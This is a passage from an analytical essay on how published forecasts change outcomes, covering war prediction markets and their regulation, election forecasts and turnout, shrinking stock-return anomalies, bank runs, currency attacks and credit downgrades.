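An hour's warning might have saved some launchers, but it could hardly have changed the odds of war, because the attack was under way or about to begin. A leak several weeks earlier, like any other warning of an attack, could have raised or lowered the odds. There seems to be no public evidence that Iran or Venezuela acted on a betting price, though either would have had good reason to keep quiet about it.

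### Bluffing with trades

Walberg, a researcher on security and Taiwan, argues that governments could use these markets to send signals. Scholars of international relations usually hold that a threat is believable only if the leader making it gives up or risks something. The political scientist James Fearon distinguished two ways to do this. A leader can spend resources at the outset, for instance by moving an army, or make a public commitment that would be humiliating to abandon.

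Sending a carrier group costs hundreds of millions of dollars, but in Walberg's example, an anonymous trader buys only millions of dollars' worth of contracts on an Israeli strike, and the price jumps from 25% to 60% within hours. Financial media then report that markets expect war. Iranian intelligence officers can't tell whether the buyer is an insider, a foreign government or a gambler, and ignoring the trade would be dangerous.

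Ibrahim and Zaki's figures suggest that this could be cheap. In the most prominent fifth of markets, a five-point move took about $57,000, so a 35-point move would take about $400,000 at the same rate. That rate may not hold, and a war contract watched around the world may be harder to move than most. But Walberg's imagined budget of $3 million leaves a wide margin, and a bluffing government could recover some of its money by selling contracts before the price falls.

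Placing bets to fake a leak would work less well the more often governments did it. Suppose Iranian officers put the chance of a strike at 25%, and know that a large anonymous purchase comes before 30% of real strikes and 10% of false alarms. Seeing one should raise their estimate to 50%. If bluffing increased those rates to 60% and 40%, the same purchase should raise their estimate only to 33%. Bluffing also depends on other people's insider trading, because without real leaks the officers would have no reason to believe a fake one. Stricter enforcement against insider trading would therefore make bluffing harder.

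Iran might respond to a believable signal by negotiating, as the bluffing government presumably hopes, or by preparing to strike first, as in the mobilisation example. Walberg also thinks the bluff could trap the government that made it. Once newspapers report a 60% chance of war, backing down may look weak to the government's own voters. A government planning a surprise attack could instead sell contracts to lower the price and reassure the target.

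The idea is plausible because it would cost a government so little, but Walberg describes no real case of one doing any of this. Outsiders would have trouble recognising a case because the accounts are pseudonymous.

### A stake in the attack

Moral hazard arises when someone can take a risk or make a decision and other people bear the harm. Goldenberg gives the examples of a commander who has bet on whether the unit will hold its position and a diplomat who has bet that ceasefire talks will fail. Holman warned US regulators of the same danger on behalf of Public Citizen, an American consumer-rights group. In *Public Citizen Comment to CFTC on Regulating Prediction Markets*, he writes that officials could exploit inside information about wars and that some people might manipulate events to enrich themselves.

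Traders can earn the most per dollar by causing an event that others think unlikely. At the price in the Maduro case, a dollar spent on "Yes" would return about $12 if the capture happened, while a dollar spent on "No", at about 92 cents a contract, would return only $1.09 if it didn't. Someone with power over the event and no conscience would earn far more by making it happen than by preventing it. When war looks almost certain, "No" contracts are cheap, and that person would earn more by stopping it.

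In January, Goldenberg wrote that there was no public evidence of US officials placing such bets. The charge against the soldier has changed that for military personnel, although a charge is not a conviction. But the soldier is accused of profiting from a secret, and the raid would presumably have gone ahead without the bet, since a soldier cannot order the capture of a president. There seems to be no documented case of a bet leading someone to start or prolong an attack.

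Bets are more likely to influence small events than large ones. A president's decision to go to war has stakes far larger than any bet, and many people watch it closely. Polymarket has offered contracts on smaller events, such as how many strikes on drug boats would take place by the end of a month and whether another oil tanker would be seized. A few people on a ship or in a command post could determine the outcome of those. A single strike can provoke retaliation, so a bet on a small event could affect the chance of a larger war.

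Changing the record of an event is easier still. According to Goldenberg, in November 2025 someone added an invented Russian advance to the front-line map that Polymarket used to settle bets on territory in Ukraine. The change appeared just in time to trigger payouts, and the person removed it after the bets had settled. When large sums depend on a war report, any map-maker, local official or journalist whose account decides a contract could face bribes or threats from people who stand to lose.

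Such tampering can harm people who don't bet. Ukrainians near the front use another map, DeepStateMap, to see which villages Russia has occupied and where the line looks weak. Goldenberg calls it a survival tool. In 2025 a developer connected it to Polymarket so users could point at a village and see the odds on it. If someone falsified a map like that to win a bet, a family might flee a safe village or stay in a dangerous one.

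### The case for betting on war

Much of the case for these markets rests on the trades that worry their critics. A soldier who bets on a secret raid makes the price more accurate, and so does an analyst who bets after studying satellite images. The price combines what they know, and neither has to publish anything. Supporters also argue that manipulators improve a market, because well-informed people can profit from the mispriced contracts they offer. Ibrahim and Zaki cite experiments that support this, though Rasooly and Rozzi's results suggest the corrections can be slow.

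Civilians could benefit from an early and accurate price. A family within range of Iranian missiles could sleep in a shelter whenever the price of an attack that night rose above 5%. That would save lives without affecting the odds of war, since no general would base a decision on where the family sleeps. The family would lose little if the price was too high. A price that was too low would be much more dangerous, and a government planning a surprise attack could have reason to push the price down.

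A market price could also help foreign governments that distrust each other's intelligence. In late 2021, French and German officials could not check the secret evidence behind the American warnings about Ukraine. A price would have given them another estimate, but they could not have known whether it came from independent information or from traders who had read the same American leaks.

Ibrahim and Zaki review studies in which markets forecast better than polls and expert panels, and conclude that the advantage is real but depends on who takes part and what they know. Most of that evidence comes from elections, such as the heavily traded US election of 2024. Similar evidence is hard to get for wars. A site may list contracts on thirty possible dates for a strike on Iran, but one decision in Washington settles them all. Thirty correct prices would amount to roughly one correct forecast,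 so calibration across war contracts can look much more reliable than it is.

The United States government once planned to run such a market. In 2003 the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency, the Pentagon's research arm, was funding the Policy Analysis Market, where traders would bet on political, economic and military developments in the Middle East. The economist Robin Hanson helped design the market, which would also have let traders bet on combinations of events, including what would happen if the United States took a particular action. On 28 July two Democratic senators, Ron Wyden and Byron Dorgan, attacked it as a way to gamble on terrorism and atrocities. The Pentagon cancelled it the next day, before anyone had traded.

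A single price for war, as in the contracts on Iran, mixes the danger with whatever traders expect governments to do about it. The plan would have priced combinations of events, giving conditional forecasts such as a 30% chance of war if the United States sends a second carrier and 45% if it doesn't. Officials could have used these forecasts to decide whether to send it, although such prices can mislead if the government tends to send carriers when war is already likely. The plan's small scale would also have limited the profit from insider trading. But traders with power over events would still have had a financial stake in them, and people would have been tempted to manipulate a price that guided American decisions.

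### What the law allows

A 2010 law allows, but does not require, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) to prohibit contracts that involve war, terrorism or assassination if it finds them contrary to the public interest. The CFTC oversees US exchanges for futures and similar contracts. In 2011 it adopted a rule whose text bans all such contracts, but lawyers disagree about whether the law permits a blanket ban. By June 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service, the agency's current leadership had not begun a review of any event contract under that rule. Exchanges it supervises listed about 1,600 new kinds of event contract in 2025, compared with an average of five a year between 2006 and 2020.

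In June 2026 the CFTC proposed a new version of the rule, under which it would judge each contract individually by the event that decides the payout. The proposal includes worked examples, several drawn from current conflicts (CFTC, 2026).

| The contract pays out depending on whether | Does it involve war or assassination? |
|---|---|
| Russia hits a target in Kyiv with a missile or drone | Yes, war |
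| China takes naval or amphibious action against Taiwan | Yes, war |
| Iran's enrichment plants still work on a given date | Yes, war, because bombing could decide it |
| Iran demolishes a plant by government order or under a deal | No |
| Maduro leaves office by a given date, for any reason | Yes, assassination, because a killing could decide it |
| A given amount of oil passes through the Strait of Hormuz | No |
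| Brent crude oil closes above $120 a barrel | No |

The two oil contracts let airlines and shipping firms insure themselves against a war without betting on the war directly. In April, Blanche Lincoln, the former senator who wrote the 2010 provision, wrote to the CFTC in support of banning contracts on military operations but allowing those that help people manage real economic risks. However, someone who knows that the navy is about to close the strait could still profit from the oil contract, and a sudden fall in its price could warn the target as well as a contract on the war itself could.

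The CFTC approved the final rule in early December 2026. According to EconoTimes' *CFTC Establishes 90-Day Review Process for Certain Event Contracts* (2026), the agency does not automatically ban any category, but expects to find the overwhelming majority of contracts that settle directly on war, terrorism or assassination contrary to the public interest. The CFTC must begin any review within ten days of listing and can take until day 90 to issue an order. If it issues none by then, the contract may stay on the exchange.

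The agency can take 90 days to review a contract, so one on a strike within the next month could open, trade and pay out before the agency reached a decision, unless the exchange agreed to suspend it. In January 2025, an exchange refused a request to suspend sports contracts during a review. The agency can speed up a decision. The rule will take effect 60 days after its official publication.

From 29 January 2027, another new rule will require US exchanges to collect data on the identity of traders in event contracts (Tupikova 2026, *CFTC Finalises Event Contract Data Reporting Rule*). That should make it easier to find an official who bets using secret information. But the public still won't know who is buying, so the rule won't help anyone watching the price during a crisis.

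Members of Congress have proposed going further. A bill by Representative Ritchie Torres would forbid federal officials and appointees to trade contracts tied to government policy when they have relevant nonpublic information. Senator Jeff Merkley has proposed a ban for government officials, and Senators Chris Murphy and Catherine Cortez Masto have sought tighter oversight of contracts on geopolitical crises. Goldenberg asks whether such bans should also cover contractors and foreign liaison officers, who often know about the same operations, and suggests that people with security clearances should have to disclose their cryptocurrency accounts.

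These measures mostly target insiders. Walberg points out that even if nobody traded on secrets, governments could still use the markets to send false signals, although a bluff would be less convincing with no real leaks to imitate. American rules also have limited reach over offshore sites. The CFTC fined Polymarket $1.4 million in 2022 for running an unregistered exchange, and in late 2025 allowed it to resume limited business in the United States through a registered intermediary. Several European Union countries treat prediction markets as illegal gambling. If a ban moves the betting abroad, newspapers can still quote the prices and foreign governments can still watch or manipulate them.

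Newspapers could reduce some of the risk without waiting for legislators. Ibrahim and Zaki recommend that journalists who quote a price also give the exchange, the exact wording of the contract, the time, the recent trading volume, and whether the latest move came in an unusual burst. A reader who knew that a jump from 25% to 60% had followed an hour of heavy buying would have a reason to wait before acting on it.

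## Election forecasts and the voters and politicians who read them

Journalists quote betting odds on wars, but nobody has shown that the odds change what readers do. Whether forecasts change behaviour is easier to study in elections, because researchers can randomly assign thousands of voters to see different forecasts and compare what they do. *Most Americans oppose election betting* (Sataua, 2026) reports that television networks were adding prediction-market prices to their coverage of the American midterm elections in October 2026. *How the 2026 Midterms Played Out on Kalshi and Polymarket* (Radde, 2026) puts trading on the 2026 elections at $2.7 billion, compared with $8.5 billion on the 2024 elections.

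An election forecast can change which candidate people support, or whether they vote at all. It is self-fulfilling if people switch to the candidate who is ahead (the bandwagon effect) and self-defeating if they switch to the one who is behind (the underdog effect). Complacency, when supporters of a seemingly sure winner stay at home, also makes a forecast self-defeating. Supporters of a seemingly sure loser may stay at home too, which has the opposite effect. Democracy Docket's *Election officials warn of the casino-ification of voting* describes this danger of market odds. Simon's 1954 proof that a published election forecast can be correct holds whether the bandwagon or underdog effect is stronger, so it doesn't show how large either one is.

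### Following the majority

Rothschild and Malhotra (2014), in *Are public opinion polls self-fulfilling prophecies?*, tested the bandwagon effect on policies instead of candidates. In the winter of 2011–12 they asked 234 Americans how likely they would be to vote for each of three proposals in a referendum: cutting troop numbers in Afghanistan, signing more free trade agreements, and paying for elections with public money. After some unrelated questions, the participants read what share of Americans supported each proposal, according to a supposed average of polls, and answered again. The researchers had picked the figure at random between 20% and 80%.

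People who read 80% ended up about 8 points more supportive than people who read 20%. The effect was largest for free trade, at 13.5 points. The effects for Afghanistan and public financing, 6.3 and 3.5 points, were too small to distinguish from chance in this sample. Free trade was the issue on which people had the weakest opinions and the least idea of what others thought, and people with strong opinions changed their views least on all three issues.

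Support differed by about eight points across a 60-point gap in the poll figures, so each point on the poll moved support by about 0.135 points. A poll that overstated support by ten points would therefore add about 1.4 points to it, and the next poll, reporting that gain, would add only another 0.2. At this rate, support would stop growing almost at once, although Rothschild and Malhotra conclude that polls can set off cascades, in which a majority keeps growing because people see that it is growing. The participants also gave their second answers right after reading the figure, and none of them was casting a vote.

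*New Study Finds Prediction Markets Are Influencing Voters* (Lee, 2026) describes a survey, supported by the Brennan Center for Justice, which found that betting odds shift voters' views of which candidates are electable. That could matter in a primary, where people often choose the candidate they think can win in November. But electability is a belief about how other people will vote, so someone can change it without changing their own vote.

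### Staying at home

The same candidate can be expected to get 55% of the vote and have an 87% chance of winning, but the first figure makes the race seem close and the second makes it seem already won. In *Projecting Confidence*, Westwood, Messing and Lelkes (2021) showed 4,151 people a forecast for an imaginary Senate race in which one candidate shared most of their views. Some saw the candidate's expected share of the vote, some the chance of winning, and some both. On average, people told to expect 55% of the vote thought the candidate would get 56.5%, while those told the candidate had an 87% chance of winning expected a vote share of 64.6%. Nearly one in ten of those who saw only the chance of winning gave that same number as the expected share of the vote.

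About 93% of people in every group said that they would vote. Saying so takes little effort, so the researchers designed a game in which voting cost money. They gave 1,171 people $15 each and assigned them to a team in each of five rounds. Players read their team's chance of winning and its expected share of the vote, both of which were actually random numbers, and could then pay $1 to vote for it. They gained $2 if their team won and lost $2 if it didn't.

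Players voted less often the further the chance of winning was from 50%. Voting fell by 3.4 percentage points when the chance was 20 points from 50%, and by 6.9 when it was 40 points away. The expected share of the vote had no detectable effect, though it only ranged from 40% to 60%. The effect of the chance of winning was no weaker among players who did well on a test of probability.

Westwood and colleagues apply these figures to the 2016 presidential election, when forecasts gave Hillary Clinton a 70% to 99% chance of winning and she lost Pennsylvania, Michigan and Wisconsin by less than one percentage point each. But in the game, players on teams that seemed sure to lose also stayed away, and they found no difference between the two sides. If supporters of both sides stay home equally, turnout falls but the result stays the same. Suppose a leading candidate has 100 supporters for every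 96 on the other side, 60% of each group normally votes, and a forecast gives the leader a 70% chance of winning.

| Who reacts to the forecast | Leader's votes | Opponent's votes | Leader's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 60.0 | 57.6 | 51.0% |
| Both sides | 56.6 | 54.3 | 51.0% |
| Only the leader's supporters | 56.6 | 57.6 | 49.6% |

The forecast changes the winner only in the last row. Westwood and colleagues have some evidence that the 2016 US presidential election resembled that case. The people who shared links to forecasting websites leaned left, and more than 30% of Democrats said in a national survey that one candidate would win "by quite a bit". But they did not observe who saw a forecast and then failed to vote, so they could not show that forecasts caused Clinton's defeat.

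Studies of real turnout mostly find smaller effects. *When Predictions Become News*, a Substack essay, reviews several of them. Its author consults for an investor in Kalshi, but the experiments it cites are independent of that connection. After a Massachusetts legislative race ended in an exact tie, Ryan Enos and Anthony Fowler reminded randomly chosen voters of the tie before the rerun, and the reminder barely changed turnout. In large field experiments, Alan Gerber and colleagues showed voters different poll results, which changed their beliefs about how close the race was but barely raised turnout. In Swiss referendums, well-publicised close polls seem to raise turnout by a few percentage points.

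Westwood and colleagues cite one large exception, a study which found that turnout in French overseas territories was 12 percentage points lower when people there voted after the release of exit polls. An exit poll leaves little doubt about the result, unlike a forecast made weeks earlier. A forecast probably has to be nearly certain before it keeps many people from voting.

A small effect on votes can still change the odds of winning considerably. On the scale used in the Senate experiment, where 55% of the vote corresponds to an 87% chance of winning, one extra percentage point in a tied race would raise the chance of winning from 50% to about 59%. An effect too small to matter in most elections could therefore decide a very close one.

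The Brexit referendum and Clinton's defeat in 2016 are weak evidence of complacency, though people often cite them. Betting odds gave Remain about a 75% chance on the day of the referendum, and forecasts in October 2016 gave Clinton 84% to 90%, but an outcome with a 25% chance should happen one time in four without any complacency. People also picked these two cases because the favourite lost, without asking whether forecasts helped favourites who won.

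### Biden's withdrawal

Election forecasts also reach officials whose decisions can affect an election far more than a single vote. Westwood and colleagues recall that in 2016 the Obama administration's confidence in a Clinton victory was reportedly one reason for its muted response to Russian interference. James Comey, the director of the FBI, told Congress shortly before the election that he was reopening an investigation into Clinton's emails, and later said he felt it was his duty to do so because he was certain that she would win. If that is right, the expectation that she would win led one official to make a decision that lowered her chances.

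*Price as Focal Point* (Nechepurenko, 2026) argues that this is the main way in which prediction markets affect politics, and takes Joe Biden's withdrawal from the 2024 presidential race as a leading example. Before Biden debated Donald Trump on 27 June, Polymarket traders put the chance that he would withdraw at about 19%. That figure rose to 33% during the debate and to about 50% by the next day. Biden withdrew on 21 July.

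The argument depends on common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows something, knows that everyone else knows it, and so on. Suppose ten major donors all privately want a candidate to withdraw, but each will say so only if at least four others will too. A confidential poll sent to the donors may change nothing, because none can tell whether the others received it or believed it. If television reports a market price that implies a 50% chance of withdrawal, each donor knows that the others have seen it. They may all speak up within a day, and the candidate may have to withdraw. The price could have this effect even if it was far too high at first.

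Biden's debate was already common knowledge among donors, who had watched it on live television and knew that other donors had too, so the price could have told them little new. Newspapers and party officials were also discussing his future. Nechepurenko accepts that the evidence cannot show whether the price hastened his withdrawal, and has no data on donations. Messages in which donors cited the odds would help, as would a fall in donations after a price jump that followed no news. Without such evidence, the simplest explanation is that traders and donors reacted to the same debate.

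Nechepurenko also claims that elites respond much more strongly than voters to published probabilities, citing Rothschild and Malhotra. Their experiment tested 234 members of the public and did not include elites as a group. It would be enough for the argument to claim that an elite's reaction can have a larger effect. Even if donors are no more impressionable than voters, a campaign may lose a million dollars when a donor reacts, rather than one vote.

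There is some evidence that donors react to poll numbers. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), several Democratic campaigns used unreliable polls in the 2026 midterms to attract donors and scare off rivals. Others in politics are warning campaigns not to trust prediction markets, judging by the full headline of *Political Operatives Warn Campaigns* (Kennard, 2026).

### An index of influence

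Nechepurenko proposes a Signal Credibility Index to predict which price moves will change behaviour. It multiplies three numbers.

The persistence term measures whether a price move lasts. It is the variance of 30-minute price changes divided by six times the variance of 5-minute changes. This ratio is 1 if successive moves are unrelated, more than 1 if they tend to continue, and less than 1 if they tend to reverse. The agreement term is the gap between buying and selling as a fraction of all trading, so it is 0 if the two are equal and 1 if everyone trades in the same direction. The breadth term is 1 minus the sum of the squares of each trader's share of the total. It is close to 1 if thousands of people hold similar amounts and 0 if one person holds everything.

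Nechepurenko applies the index to three events of 2024, using the price of a Trump victory on Polymarket.

| Event | Immediate move | Move after four hours | Index | Predicted influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biden–Trump debate | +11.1 points | +2.0 points | 0.15 | Weak |
| Attempt to assassinate Trump | +10.9 points | +10.9 points | 0.68 | Strong |
| Biden's withdrawal | −3.9 points | −2.0 points | 0.22 | Weak |

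The measured price moves show that some shocks last and others fade, but the index is much less reliable. The study Nechepurenko drew on did not report how concentrated trading was, so Nechepurenko assumed the same moderate level for all three events and judged the balance of buying and selling from a description. Different guesses could change the index substantially. For example, if the persistence term after the debate was 0.8 and the breadth term was 1, an index of 0.15 would mean that about 59% of the trading was buying. If 75% had been buying, the index would have been 0.40, well above the figure for Biden's withdrawal.

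The breadth term would also barely reflect the concentration of trading that worries critics of these markets. The Anti-Corruption Data Collective's *A Handful of Bettors Are Setting the Odds on the 2026 Midterms* reports that ten accounts accounted for 17% of Polymarket's trading on this year's congressional races. Even if one of those accounts had done nearly all of that trading, the sum of squares would be only about 0.03, and the index would fall by about 3%. A manipulator who only bought would also raise the agreement term, so the index could rate a manipulated price as more credible than an honest price that traders disagreed about.

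The predictions are also untested. Nechepurenko never estimates how high the index must be before people act, and three events would be too few to estimate it from. No one knows whether donors or journalists responded more to the price after the assassination attempt than after the debate. According to the index, the debate should have had little effect, but it began the campaign's biggest change of mind among party leaders. This doesn't quite count as a failed prediction, because the index used the price of a Trump victory, which fell back within hours. The contract on Biden's withdrawal, which would have suited this purpose better, was still priced at about 50% the next day.

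### Influence without accuracy

Nechepurenko cites a study in which Joshua Clinton and TaeYoung Huang examined more than 2,500 prediction markets from the 2024 election cycle. On PredictIt, a small exchange that had long capped each trader's stake at $850, 93% of markets predicted the outcome better than chance. The figure was 78% on Kalshi and 67% on Polymarket, which had the most trading and publicity. Nechepurenko concludes that a market's influence has little to do with its accuracy, and that the most influential site in 2024 was the least accurate.

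Clinton and Huang compare whole sites, but people read individual prices. Undark's *Prediction Markets Aren't Likely to Replace Polling* (2026) reports that Polymarket gave Trump a 58% chance of winning the presidency, while most polling forecasters saw a very close race. The contract that journalists quoted most thus favored the eventual winner, and many of the site's mistakes must have been in contracts that few people read. Clinton and Huang's scores may also depend partly on which contracts each site offered. Nechepurenko cites another study, by Rajiv Sethi and colleagues, that tested whether a trader who believed a forecast could have made money by betting on it. Prediction markets did better on this test than statistical models based on polls.

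Trump's victory is only weak evidence that 58% was a better forecast than 50%. Someone who had thought the two forecasts equally likely to be right should have given the 58% forecast a 54% chance of being right after he won. In a paper quoted in *Why are we making probabilistic election forecasts?* (2024), the political scientists Justin Grimmer, Dean Knox and Sean Westwood argue that presidential elections are too rare to show which forecasters are good. Large wars are even rarer, so the same argument would also apply to forecasts of them.

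Nechepurenko's point about timing is stronger. In the summer of 2024, when the question of Biden's future made Polymarket most prominent, the presidential market was still so thin that a given amount of buying moved the price more than ten times as far as it did close to the election. A new contract on a border crisis would probably be just as thin in its first days, when ministers have the most choices left. But Ibrahim and Zaki found that journalists mostly quote heavily traded markets, which would keep some of these early prices out of the news.

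A thin market can also reflect one person's opinion. In 2024 a French trader bet about $45 million on Trump and pushed up Trump's price for a while. According to *When Predictions Become News*, the trader had commissioned private polls and was trying to make money. Donors who took the price for the view of a crowd would have been partly relying on one man's judgment and his private polls. In *Manipulation in Prediction Markets*, Smart, Mark and colleagues (2026) simulated an election market with a rich, biased trader. The price moved only temporarily, but it took longer to recover when other traders copied the market price instead of relying on their own information. They regard the effect of such prices on elections as unresolved.

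Rochberg expected forecasters to lose influence once people knew they were inaccurate, but that did not happen quickly after most of them missed Trump's victory in 2016. On the night of the 2018 midterms, the forecasting website FiveThirtyEight misread partial results and briefly gave the Republicans a 60% chance of winning the House of Representatives. The Republicans' odds on PredictIt rose above 50%, and yields on US government bonds jumped by two to four hundredths of a percentage point. Westwood and colleagues take this as evidence that forecasts still moved markets, though traders may have misread the same partial results themselves.

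### From voters to war cabinets

The small average effects in these experiments do not carry over to war. One person's odd reaction to a forecast hardly matters among millions of voters, but in a war cabinet of five it may largely determine the group's response. Comey's letter is a better model for a general's reaction to a forecast than the turnout figures from the voting game, though one case cannot show how often officials react like that.

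The finding about wording probably carries over to conflict forecasts. A constant 20% monthly risk of invasion is the same as a 93% risk over a year, but a minister could easily treat the first as tolerable and the second as an emergency. Officials may handle such numbers better than the public, though skill with probability made no difference in the voting game. The response function therefore depends on how the institute words its forecast as well as on the probability. Asking officials how they would react is unlikely to reveal much, since people in the Senate experiment said they would vote regardless of the forecast they saw.

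A complacent voter can stay at home because one vote hardly matters, but a defence minister knows that calling up the reserves matters a great deal. Israeli leaders held back their reserves in October 1973 partly because they thought an attack was unlikely, not because they expected others to defend the country. Allied governments are more like voters, because each may leave expensive deterrence to the others if peace looks safe. A reassuring forecast could then raise the risk of war.

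Forecasts of who will win a war can have an effect much like the bandwagon effect in elections, because allies, local militias and soldiers, like donors, have reason to avoid the losing side. The American forecast of a quick Ukrainian defeat may have discouraged arms shipments this way. Common knowledge may matter more in war than in an election, because a soldier who expects the rest of the unit to flee has a strong reason to flee first.

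An election also takes place on a fixed day whatever forecasters publish, whereas an attacker who reads that the other side expects an invasion in March can invade in February.

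## Financial forecasts that erase or create what they predict

Investors react to forecasts within hours or years, while voters react once an election, and exchanges record every price. Financial researchers therefore have hundreds of cases in which a published forecast may have changed its own outcome, while conflict researchers have a handful. Some of these forecasts are self-defeating, as when investors read that a certain kind of share is too cheap and buy it until it no longer is. Others can be self-fulfilling, as when a forecast that a bank will fail sets off a run that makes it fail.

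### Patterns that shrink after publication

Finance journals have published hundreds of patterns that seem to predict which shares will do well. One is momentum, in which shares that have recently risen tend to keep rising. Researchers usually test a pattern by calculating what an investor would have earned by buying the shares it predicts will do well and selling short those it predicts will do badly. Selling short means selling borrowed shares to profit if they fall. Once published, the result serves as a public forecast that the same strategy will make money.

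If a pattern in stock returns was a fluke, the profit from trading on it should vanish as soon as the original data end. If it was real and investors learned about it from the journal, the profit should last until publication and then shrink. McLean and Pontiff (2016), in *Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?*, used this difference in timing to study 97 patterns from 80 papers. For each pattern, they calculated a portfolio's return in the original study's years, in the gap of nearly five years before publication, and after publication. The average return was 0.58% a month in the original years. It was 26% lower in the gap and 58% lower after publication.

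Some investors had probably read drafts and begun trading early, so McLean and Pontiff treat 26% as the most that flukes could explain. They attribute at least the other 32 percentage points to investors who learned from the publication. Trading patterns support this explanation, since people traded these shares more after publication and short sellers bet more heavily against the shares that the papers disfavoured. Returns held roughly steady for the first two years after publication and fell again in the third, though these year-by-year estimates are noisy.

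A self-defeating forecast of this kind need not erase the whole profit, because investors stop trading on it when the remaining profit no longer covers their costs and risks. Suppose a pattern earns 0.6% a month while nobody knows about it, and trading removes half of whatever return a journal announces. The correct forecast is then 0.4%, by the same arithmetic as in the defence example.

### Publication or cheaper trading?

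Trading also became much cheaper over the same decades, which would have shrunk many patterns even without publication. McLean and Pontiff allowed for this by comparing each pattern with the others in the same month, and still found a 53% drop after publication. Researchers with more recent data are less sure of publication's effect.

Chen, Lopez-Lira and Zimmermann (2022), in *Does Peer-Reviewed Research Help Predict Stock Returns?*, had a computer search 29,000 accounting ratios for ones that would have made money in the same years as each published pattern. After those years, the published patterns kept 53% of their original return and the computer's ratios kept 51%. If publication had caused most of the decline, ratios that no journal had featured should have kept much more of their return. Also allowing for a general fall in returns after 2004 reduced the decline that followed the end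 of the original data from 42% to about zero for most patterns, although the margin of error was nearly 30 points either way.

The comparison probably understates the effect of publication. Many of the computer's best ratios measured things that published papers also covered, such as how fast a company was investing or issuing shares. Investors who traded on the papers would also have weakened those ratios' power to predict returns.

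Flukes seem to matter less than McLean and Pontiff's ceiling allowed. *Publication Bias in Asset Pricing Research* (Chen and Zimmermann, 2022) estimates that flukes account for only 10% to 15% of the original returns, so most of the decline was a real change in the market. That estimate doesn't establish the cause, but *What Useful Alphas?* (Chen and Welch, 2026) credits both publication and cheaper trading. In its data, the median pattern earned 0.48% a month up to 2005 and 0.19% afterwards, or only 0.07% without the smallest companies.

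Evidence from abroad suggests that readers must also be able to act on what they read. Jacobs and Müller (2020), in *Anomalies Across the Globe*, examined 241 patterns in 39 stock markets and found a reliable decline after publication only in the United States. Investors elsewhere could read the same journals, but they suggest that barriers to trading kept those investors from exploiting the patterns. In *Why and how systematic strategies decay* (2021), a study of 72 patterns, the year of publication alone explained 30% of the variation in how far performance fell, with later patterns fading more. Investors may have become quicker to copy new research, or the later patterns may have included more flukes.

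Publication probably did shrink many American patterns, but 32 points is better read as one estimate of its effect than as a minimum.

### Why a sound bank can fail

Suppose 100 people have each deposited $100 in a bank, which has lent out all $10,000. If the bank waits a year, the loans will bring in $11,000, enough to pay everyone $110. If it has to sell them today, it will get only $6,000. Anyone who asks today receives $100 until the money runs out, and those who wait share what is left next year.

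| Depositors who withdraw today | Each of them gets | Each who waits gets |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | $110 |
| 10 | $100 | $102 |
| 20 | $100 | $92 |
| 40 | $100 | $61 |
| 100 | $60 on average | – |

A depositor does better to wait if they expect fewer than 12 withdrawals, and to hurry to the bank if they expect more. Depositors can therefore be acting sensibly both on a calm day and in a run, which is how several different forecasts for the newspaper's bank in the first section could each be correct. The economists Douglas Diamond and Philip Dybvig published the classic model of this in 1983. In the UBS profile *Douglas Diamond*, he describes the depositor's reasoning as "if you think everybody's going to run out, you better get there first".

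Their remedy was deposit insurance. If the government guarantees deposits, leaving money in the bank is safe whatever other people do, so a forecast of failure gives nobody a reason to run. The Nobel Prize's *The laureates explained the central role of banks in financial crises* (2022) notes that, in theory, a government offering this insurance never has to pay out.

### What happened to banks after rumours

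American newspapers from before deposit insurance can show how often runs destroyed sound banks. Correia, Luck and Verner (2026), in *Bank Runs With and Without Bank Failure*, used language models to find reports of 3,984 runs on individual banks between 1863 and 1934. A run raised a bank's chance of failing that year by 38 percentage points, but more banks survived runs than failed. After a run, 59% of the weakest tenth of banks, judged by their accounts, failed, while the strongest tenth seldom did.

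The closest matches to the run on Merton's invented bank are 53 runs that newspapers blamed on misinformation or confusion. Only 11% of those banks, or about six, failed, and they tended to be weak or fraudulent already. The others survived by getting new money from their owners, borrowing from other banks, or refusing withdrawals for a while. But the average survivor's deposits and loans shrank by about 7% of its assets and stayed down for more than four years.

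The 11% may be too low. A journalist whose local bank had reopened could easily blame a false rumour, while one whose bank had collapsed would look for bad loans, which would make rumours seem more harmless than they were. But *Failing Banks* (Correia, Luck and Verner, 2026) predicts most American bank failures from 1863 to 2024 fairly well using public financial statements alone. Rumours therefore seem to have rarely ruined sound banks, though a run could decide when a weak bank failed.

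### Attacks on a currency

A government that pegs its currency promises to buy it at a fixed price. Speculators attack the peg by borrowing the currency and selling it, hoping to buy it back for less after the government gives up. *Unique Equilibrium in a Model of Self-Fulfilling Currency Attacks* (Morris and Shin, 1998) distinguishes three kinds of currency: those so weak that the government would abandon the peg anyway, those so strong that an attack could never be profitable, and those that are "ripe for attack", where the peg survives unless enough people sell.

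Suppose a currency peg will break if enough speculators sell the currency. Selling costs each speculator $1, and sellers receive $5 if the peg breaks, so selling is profitable on average if the chance of a break is above 20%. If all the speculators believe a published forecast of 30%, they all sell and the peg breaks. If they believe a forecast of 10%, nobody sells and the peg holds. Because a believed forecast leads either everyone or nobody to sell, only forecasts of zero and 100% can be correct.

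Morris and Shin showed that only one of the two outcomes may be possible if speculators have slightly different information about the economy. A speculator whose information is on the borderline between selling and holding back can't tell whether most others have seen slightly better or slightly worse news, so any share of sellers from none to all seems equally likely. If the peg breaks once 60% sell, this speculator sees a 40% chance of a break, which is high enough to make selling worthwhile. At these costs, an attack brings down any peg that would break with fewer than 80% selling. If selling cost $3, that figure would be 40%, so a tax on such trades could protect some currencies.

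A public forecast can make both outcomes possible again by creating common knowledge among speculators, as a televised betting price might among donors. Morris and Shin conclude that it matters how public the information is, not how much of it there is.

### Does a downgrade cause defaults?

Rating agencies such as Moody's grade borrowers by how likely they are to repay, so a downgrade is a public forecast that default has become more likely. The downgrade can also help cause a default. Suppose a company owes $1 billion and earns $60 million a year before interest. At an interest rate of 5%, it makes a profit of $10 million. If lenders respond to a downgrade by charging 7%, it loses $10 million. A company with the same debt that earned $200 million would still make a profit of $130 million at the higher rate.

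Some contracts also oblige a downgraded company to hand over cash at once. On 15 September 2008 the main agencies downgraded the insurer AIG, and as a result it owed its trading partners billions of dollars more in collateral. The next day the Federal Reserve rescued it with a loan of up to $85 billion. But AIG had already lost heavily on its guarantees of mortgage securities, so the downgrade hastened a crisis that had other causes.

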